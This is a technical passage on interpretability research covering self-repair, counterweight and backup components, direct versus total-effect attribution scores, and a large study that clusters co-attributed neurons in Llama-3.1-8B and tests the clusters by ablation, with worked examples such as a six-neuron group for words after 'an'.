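Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and they doubted that one mechanism could explain it. They estimated that perhaps 30% came from the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation scales up the remaining contributions to the logits.

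Another component could supply the missing 0.3 in two ways. It could be a backup that contributes only after the ablation, or it could normally subtract 0.3 and stop when the head is ablated.

| | Dormant backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Other component's score before ablation | 0 | −0.3 |
| Other component's score after ablation | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total-effect gradient score of the head | 0.5 | 0.2 |

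Ablation gives the same result in both cases, but the total-effect gradient does not. The gradient includes the counterweight's effect, because the counterweight responds to small changes in the head's output, but omits the backup's effect if small changes are not enough to activate the backup.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence for counterweights in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the core's signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (halfway between true and false) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict. They fitted a straight line:

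contribution = own + γλ

Components with a negative γ are counterweights. For example, a component with an own value of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes −2 normally, 1 when the core is neutral, and 4 when the core's signal is reversed.

Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted contributions at intermediate values fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

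The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small when the model had to name the recipient of an object. Of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the rule extends to other tasks, especially text generation. In the four larger models, they chose components whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about neurons in general.

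If counterweights are common, they should appear in an ordinary correlation matrix without any ablation. They would oppose the core more strongly when its signal is stronger, so their scores should correlate negatively with the core's. Setting negative values to zero, as the ADAG pipeline does, would discard this evidence. A dormant backup would not appear either way, because its scores stay near zero until something else fails.

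The same λ scale shows why setting a neuron to zero may not be neutral. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false version. The halfway point is 2, so an activation of 0 corresponds to λ = −2. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than the false statement does. Setting it to 2 would remove the signal without reversing it.

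Dormant backups require joint ablation, as do redundant neurons like the two below the ceiling. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a set of primary attention heads in GPT-2 Small and looks for the heads that back them up. It then checks whether previously identified backups rank above the other heads. The AUROC was 0.92 when the primary set included one head that did not belong, and 0.74 when it included four. Removing other sets of heads that did similar damage or lay at a similar depth did not reproduce the ranking. Joint ablation can therefore find backups, but the researcher needs a good idea of what to remove first. A correlation matrix might suggest a primary group, and co-ablation could then add members that the matrix missed.

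### Effects through later neurons

Direct scores also leave out the effects that neurons have through later neurons. Suppose an early neuron writes in a direction that doesn't directly affect any logit, but a later neuron reads that direction and raises a logit by 3. The early neuron's direct score is 0, but its total-effect score is 3, because ablating it would lower the logit by 3. The later neuron's total-effect score is also 3.

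Adding these two scores would count the same contribution twice. The completeness property holds within a layer, so a total-effect matrix that covers several layers cannot divide the logit among all its neurons.

Neither kind of score is enough to tell how two neurons are related. In these examples, the later neuron responds in proportion to the earlier one except in the last row:

| Relation between the neurons | Direct scores, earlier and later | Total-effect scores, earlier and later |
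|---|---|---|
| The later neuron passes the signal on | 0 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| The later neuron erases the output | 3 and −3 | 0 and −3 |
| The later neuron is a counterweight | 3 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| Each contributes independently | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

The first and last rows have identical total-effect scores. If the same inputs activate both neurons in each pair, a total-effect matrix gives both pairs a high correlation, although only the first pair is part of a causal chain. Direct scores distinguish the two cases. Computing both the total-effect and direct-effect matrices takes more work but shows which groups depend on connections between layers. If ablating the earlier neuron then changes the later one's activation, that would confirm a chain.

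Yao and colleagues compared direct and total effects and showed that the difference matters in real models. Ahmad and colleagues also found components whose output vectors clearly favoured or suppressed truth-related words but which had no effect on the verdict or worked against it.

Even scores that trace more of the model's computation are unreliable for neurons with very small effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a logit back through a transformer, compared its scores for 1,024 attention heads with activation patching and found a rank correlation of only 0.39. It attributes this to about 900 heads that had almost no effect, so slight noise could change their order. Such components are a bigger problem in a correlation matrix, where a column of noise has as much weight as any other. Removing columns whose scores stay near zero would help if the scores include indirect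 effects and rescaling. With direct scores, this filter would remove the entropy neurons and many early neurons that matter.

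## Groups of neurons that score together in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov and colleagues have run the largest search for neurons that score highly together. They scored MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, grouped the neurons that often ranked near the top on the same prompts, and ablated the groups on ten million new prompts. The ablations are needed because each score comes from a single gradient, which can miss redundant neurons and dormant backup neurons.

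### From scores to a graph

The score is the size of a neuron's activation times the slope of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues kept the five neurons with the highest scores and discarded the scores themselves. They used layers 0 to 29, so each prompt produced a list of 150 neurons. They left out the last two layers because the scores there were spread over more neurons, even on single prompts. The search therefore excluded any entropy neurons in the last layer.

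For each pair of neurons, they then counted the prompts on which both made the list. Raw counts favour neurons that make the list often, so they converted each count into a z-score:

z = (shared prompts − number expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

If one neuron makes the list on *a* of N prompts and another on *b*, they should share about *ab*/N prompts by chance. With five places for 14,336 neurons in each layer, an average neuron makes the list on about 3,500 of ten million prompts. Two such neurons would share 1.2 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If they share 11, the z-score is 8.8. Two neurons that each make the list on a million prompts would share 100,000 by chance, so sharing 100,000 gives a z-score of 0.

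Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons if they shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8. The minimum count is needed because rare neurons can have a very high z-score even when they share few prompts. If two neurons each made the list on ten prompts, sharing just one would give them a z-score of about 316.

If every neuron made the list equally often and independently, several thousand of the 92 billion pairs would pass the threshold of 8 by chance, because counts with an expected value near 1 don't follow a bell curve. These links would be weak and scattered, so they would be unlikely to form groups in the next step.

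### How the z-scores relate to correlations

The lists amount to a score matrix in which every entry is 1 or 0. The z-score is then closely related to the Pearson correlation r between two columns:

z = r × √(N − 1)

This is exact if the standard deviation is that of random overlap between two neurons that each make the list on a fixed number of prompts. Shilov and colleagues describe their z-score in words, without a formula. Another common version divides by the square root of the expected count, which gives almost the same result for neurons that rarely make the list.

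A z-score threshold of 8 removes most chance links but does little to select strong ones, because with ten million prompts it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.0025. The two average neurons that shared 11 of their 3,500 prompts would pass, even though each usually appears on the list without the other.

The z-score also depends on the number of prompts. A correlation of 0.01 gives a z-score of 32 with ten million prompts and 10 with one million. The same thresholds therefore require stronger correlations in a smaller dataset.

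This kind of graph is much easier to store than a full matrix, because each prompt adds to only 11,175 pair counts and the graph keeps only the pairs that pass both thresholds.

The saving comes with a loss of detail. A layer's top five neurons all count equally, and every neuron ranked lower counts as if it had no effect. Every layer also has five neurons counted on every prompt, even when the layer hardly affects the answer.

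### Dividing the graph

Shilov and colleagues found groups using the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) developed in *From Louvain to Leiden* to fix a fault in the Louvain algorithm. Both algorithms start with every neuron in its own group and move neurons one at a time to whichever group most improves a quality score. They then treat each group as a single point and repeat the process.

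The fault arises when a neuron that connects two halves of a group moves to another group. The halves may stay together as one group even though no link joins them. In tests, Traag and colleagues found that up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. The Leiden algorithm checks whether each group should be split before merging it into a point, which guarantees that every group is connected.

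The quality score in the Llama study is the Constant Potts Model. For a graph of z-scores, it equals

sum over groups of (total z inside the group − γ × number of pairs in the group)

The resolution γ works as a price per pair, so a group has to have an average z-score above γ to be worth forming. Suppose A and B have a z-score of 400, B and C have 300, and A and C have 100. The quality of three possible divisions depends on γ:

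| Division | γ = 128 | γ = 256 | γ = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 416 | 32 | −736 |
| A and B together, C alone | 272 | 144 | −112 |
| All separate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 256, C does not join the group with A and B, even though its link to B is above 256, because its average link to the two is only 200.

Unlike the modularity score, this rule doesn't merge small groups just because the graph is large, which matters in a search for groups of six neurons among 430,080. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011) illustrates the difference with a ring of fully connected groups, each joined to the next by one link. With five nodes per group, standard modularity starts merging neighbouring groups once the ring has more than 22 of them. The Constant Potts Model merges them only if γ is below 0.04, however long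 the ring is.

Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six resolutions, doubling from 32 to 1,024. By the formula above, these correspond to average correlations of about 0.01 to 0.32. They pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

Groups from the six resolutions together passed the causal tests on 10.28% of held-out prompts, compared with 5.74% for the best single resolution, 256. Adding eight more resolutions raised the share only to 10.37%. The same six were also the best choice on the discovery prompts, where they covered 10.21%, so the groups worked about as well on new text of the same kind.

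### The causal tests

All three tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the ablation. D is 0 if nothing changes. If the model originally gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the ablation changes these to 33% and 67%, D is about 0.71, using natural logarithms.

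A group must meet three conditions to pass on a prompt. Removing the group must give a divergence of at least 0.7, and so must removing all MLP neurons in the tested layers except the always-on ones. Keeping only the group and the always-on neurons in those layers must give a divergence of at most 0.2. This last limit is fairly loose, because in the same example a change to 63% and 37% gives 0.19. A group could therefore pass as sufficient even though the top token lost 27 percentage points.

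Shilov and colleagues tested each group on prompts where at least one member was in the top five of its layer. They tried every unbroken stretch of the group's list of layers, so a group spread over six layers had 21 chances to pass on each prompt. A pass over part of the list gives no information about the members in the other layers.

Shilov and colleagues call a held-out prompt "explained" if at least one group passes on it, and 10.3% of the prompts met this standard. The explanation can be partial, because a group needs to pass in only one layer, while the other layers and all the attention heads keep running. Coverage was 8.7% when one group had to pass over at least four layers at once, and 3.3% when it had to pass over at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons accounted for much of the total, covering 6.7% of prompts for at least one layer and 2.5% for at least eight.

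### How much comes from the grouping

A group might pass only because it contains one powerful neuron. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues took groups that had passed on at least one prompt and randomly swapped neurons between them within each layer. This kept the groups' sizes and layers and the overall set of neurons the same, but changed which neurons were grouped together. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, the first 10,000 shuffled groups covered 2.91% of held-out prompts, compared with 9.94% for the original groups.

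The choice of partners therefore matters a great deal, but nearly a third of the coverage is possible without the right ones. The gap doesn't show which individual passes depend on the grouping. Comparing each group with its strongest member alone would test this more directly.

The same experiment compared eight scoring rules, selecting the top five neurons per layer under each. All the slopes below are absolute values:

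| Score | Held-out prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × slope of the top token's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same slope | 9.04% |
| Activation × slope of the actual next token's log-probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × slope of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Slope of the top token's log-probability alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
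| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Whether the target was the top token or the margin made only a small difference to the results. Leaving out the slope had a large effect, and the resulting groups, based only on activations, covered slightly less than the shuffled groups, which at least contained neurons already known to affect predictions.

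This is the clearest evidence that attribution finds groups that activations miss, but the comparison uses the score both to select neurons for the lists and, through those lists, to link them. A neuron can be highly active without affecting the answer, so an activation rule may fail at selection, before any grouping takes place. A fairer test of the grouping would select neurons by attribution and then compare correlations of their activations with correlations of their attribution scores. The causal tests are also biased toward slopes, because they measure changes in the model's prediction, which the slopes estimate.

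### Checking the scores against known neurons

Before searching for groups, Shilov and colleagues checked their scores against a known mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds six to August's number, eight, to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same addition mechanism for different tasks, and its internal signals repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits ordinary decimal addition.

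The mechanism includes 28 neurons in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found them by learning which directions in the model's activations controlled its answers, then selecting neurons that write in those directions. Shilov and colleagues instead ranked all neurons in the layer by their average score on 256 prompts for each of four tasks:

| Task | Known neurons | Number in the top 40 by score |
|---|---|---|
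| Addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

On average, 40 neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would include fewer than 0.1 known neurons. The score therefore finds most of the mechanism with one forward and one backward pass per prompt. But it missed 11 of the 28 neurons for plain addition, and most of the top 40 for months and weekdays weren't in the reference set. Some of the neurons outside the reference set may be false positives, and others may do a different part of the task.

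This check covers only the scores, not the groups. The search later found an addition group with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, so that group can include only a fraction of the 28.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Shilov and colleagues studied one group in detail. It has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, and after "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel. The full group passed the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in "an", always as an article.

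That figure shows that the group rarely passes on other prompts, but not how often it matters after "an". To find out, the researchers drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group passed on them. They applied each ablation only to the six layers:

| Ablation | Median divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
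| Remove all MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's probability averaged 0.57 before ablation, so removing the six neurons changed most of it. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons largely preserved the prediction. The group wasn't necessary for some prompts, such as those where "example" follows "to give you an". The model probably has another way of completing such common phrases.

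Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote words that don't fit after "an", and normally the six outweigh them.

For comparison, the researchers removed six neurons chosen at random, and most predictions barely changed. Removing six other high-scoring neurons from the same layers would have been a stronger baseline.

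### Redundancy inside the group

To find out what each member of the "an" group contributes, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passed and tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing its members. They kept all other MLP neurons in the six layers off, except the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
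| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when kept alone, but removing only that neuron from the full group changes little. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other.

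The six neurons aren't exact copies, since the layer 14 neuron alone is much more effective than the neurons in layers 2, 8 and 13 together. Those three still reduce the divergence from 4.56 to 2.20, so at least one of them contributes. But the pair in layers 5 and 14 is almost as effective as all six, which makes the group's size somewhat arbitrary. The smallest sufficient group would have two neurons, while a group that included every contributing neuron would have more.

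Testing one neuron at a time would have missed the group. A gradient can also give redundant neurons scores close to zero, as in the earlier example with a ceiling. Ranking neurons within each layer probably helped here, because a neuron with a small score can still make the list if it scores higher than most of its layer. The six are also in six different layers, so they were never ranked against each other.

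Another group shows the opposite pattern. It has seven neurons in four layers between 23 and 27 and helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. On a prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model gives "Delta" a probability of almost 1 when the file is mentioned again. Without the group, its top prediction is "location", with a probability of 0.85.

Removing one neuron in layer 23 from this group raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The neuron is in the group's earliest layer, so it may drive the later members, or the later members may contribute little. Ablating it and recording the later members' activations would help distinguish these explanations. Shuffling would move this neuron to a different group, which might then pass on many of the same prompts. Neurons like it may therefore account for part of the shuffled groups' coverage.

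A high z-score doesn't distinguish neurons that can replace each other from neurons that depend on one critical member, because both kinds can make the list on the same prompts.

### What the groups do

To classify the groups, Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 groups. These were the groups found at a resolution of 256 that passed on at least ten held-out prompts. The middle column gives each class's share of the prompts that these groups explained.

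| What the groups do | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a common phrase | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Hold down a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Handle formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Handle grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Finish a word that has been split into tokens | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Promote the vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieve or compute an answer | 2.9% | 3.7% |
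| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most groups handle fairly local choices, such as completing "each other" or closing a bracket. Grammar groups are few but widely used. One, with nine neurons in nine layers, selects "are" or "is" after "there". In a prompt about sorting ten cards into five envelopes that ends with "so that there", the model's top prediction is "are", but without this group it becomes "is".

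Groups for complex tasks are less common. A group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication. Without it, the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. The group also matters for division and for converting kilometres to miles, which suggests that it performs a calculation and doesn't just recognise one kind of text.

Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad, and that automated descriptions can overlook inconsistent behaviour. Many behaviours, unlike "an", have no clear boundary, so it is hard to collect every prompt on which a group should matter.

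### What the search can miss

Some of the missing behaviours are rare. If a mechanism matters on fewer than five of the ten million discovery prompts, its neurons can't reach the minimum count through that mechanism alone. Shilov and colleagues added about 470,000 prompts to cover other behaviours, including computer code, quiz questions, memorised texts and grammar in four other languages, but found that the groups still depended on the discovery data. The 10.3% figure therefore depends on this search and its particular mix of text, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain.

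The search scores neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may read the two numbers at earlier tokens and others may add them at the end, but the search would score only the second set. The causal tests also ablate neurons only at the last token, so a group can pass as sufficient while depending on unablated neurons at earlier tokens.

Dropping the sign has drawbacks, but it can help find neurons that suppress a token. One group of two neurons in layer 29 suppresses the word "fractions". After "we could conceivably give", the model's top prediction is "fractions", with a probability of 0.21, and removing the group raises that probability to 0.74. A ranking by positive scores would probably have missed these neurons, because together they lower the token that the researchers used as the target. Keeping the sign alongside each list entry would preserve this advantage and also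 show which linked neurons oppose each other.

The Leiden algorithm also assigns each neuron to only one group at each resolution. Pooling the groups from six resolutions allows some overlap, but only between groups found at different resolutions.

The harm from this restriction depends partly on how many neurons have several roles. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the company behind the Llama study, estimates that about 70% of neurons in a sample from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Even a neuron with one meaning may serve several groups. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, for instance, could help choose both verbs and pronouns.

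### Modules built from activations

Yu and colleagues divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, into much larger groups. They standardised each neuron's activations, took absolute values and averaged them over the tokens in each text. Their algorithm assigned every neuron and every text to one of 5 to 20 modules, so that neurons were highly active on the texts in their own module. It alternated between moving neurons and moving texts until no move improved the grouping.

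The algorithm maximises the average activation inside the modules multiplied by a balance score. For K modules, the balance score is

B = K / (sum over modules of 1 / (number of neurons × number of texts))

A very small module makes one term in the sum large and B small. The method therefore favours modules of similar size, which rules out groups as small as the six-neuron group for "an". With at most 20 modules for a whole model, the average module contains thousands of neurons.

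The modules correspond to broad subjects and skills, such as mathematics, programming and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10 in the 3-billion-parameter model, a general writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. The modules are probably this broad largely because scores are averaged over all the tokens in a text, so they reflect what the whole text is about. A score at the last token would instead reflect what determines the next word.

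To test the modules, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each module. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 82.4% of new texts, compared with 79.1% for modules from *k*-means, a standard clustering method. This shows that the modules' activations contain information about the category, but testing whether the model needs a module's neurons to handle texts in that category would require ablating the module and measuring how much worse the model performs on those texts and on others.
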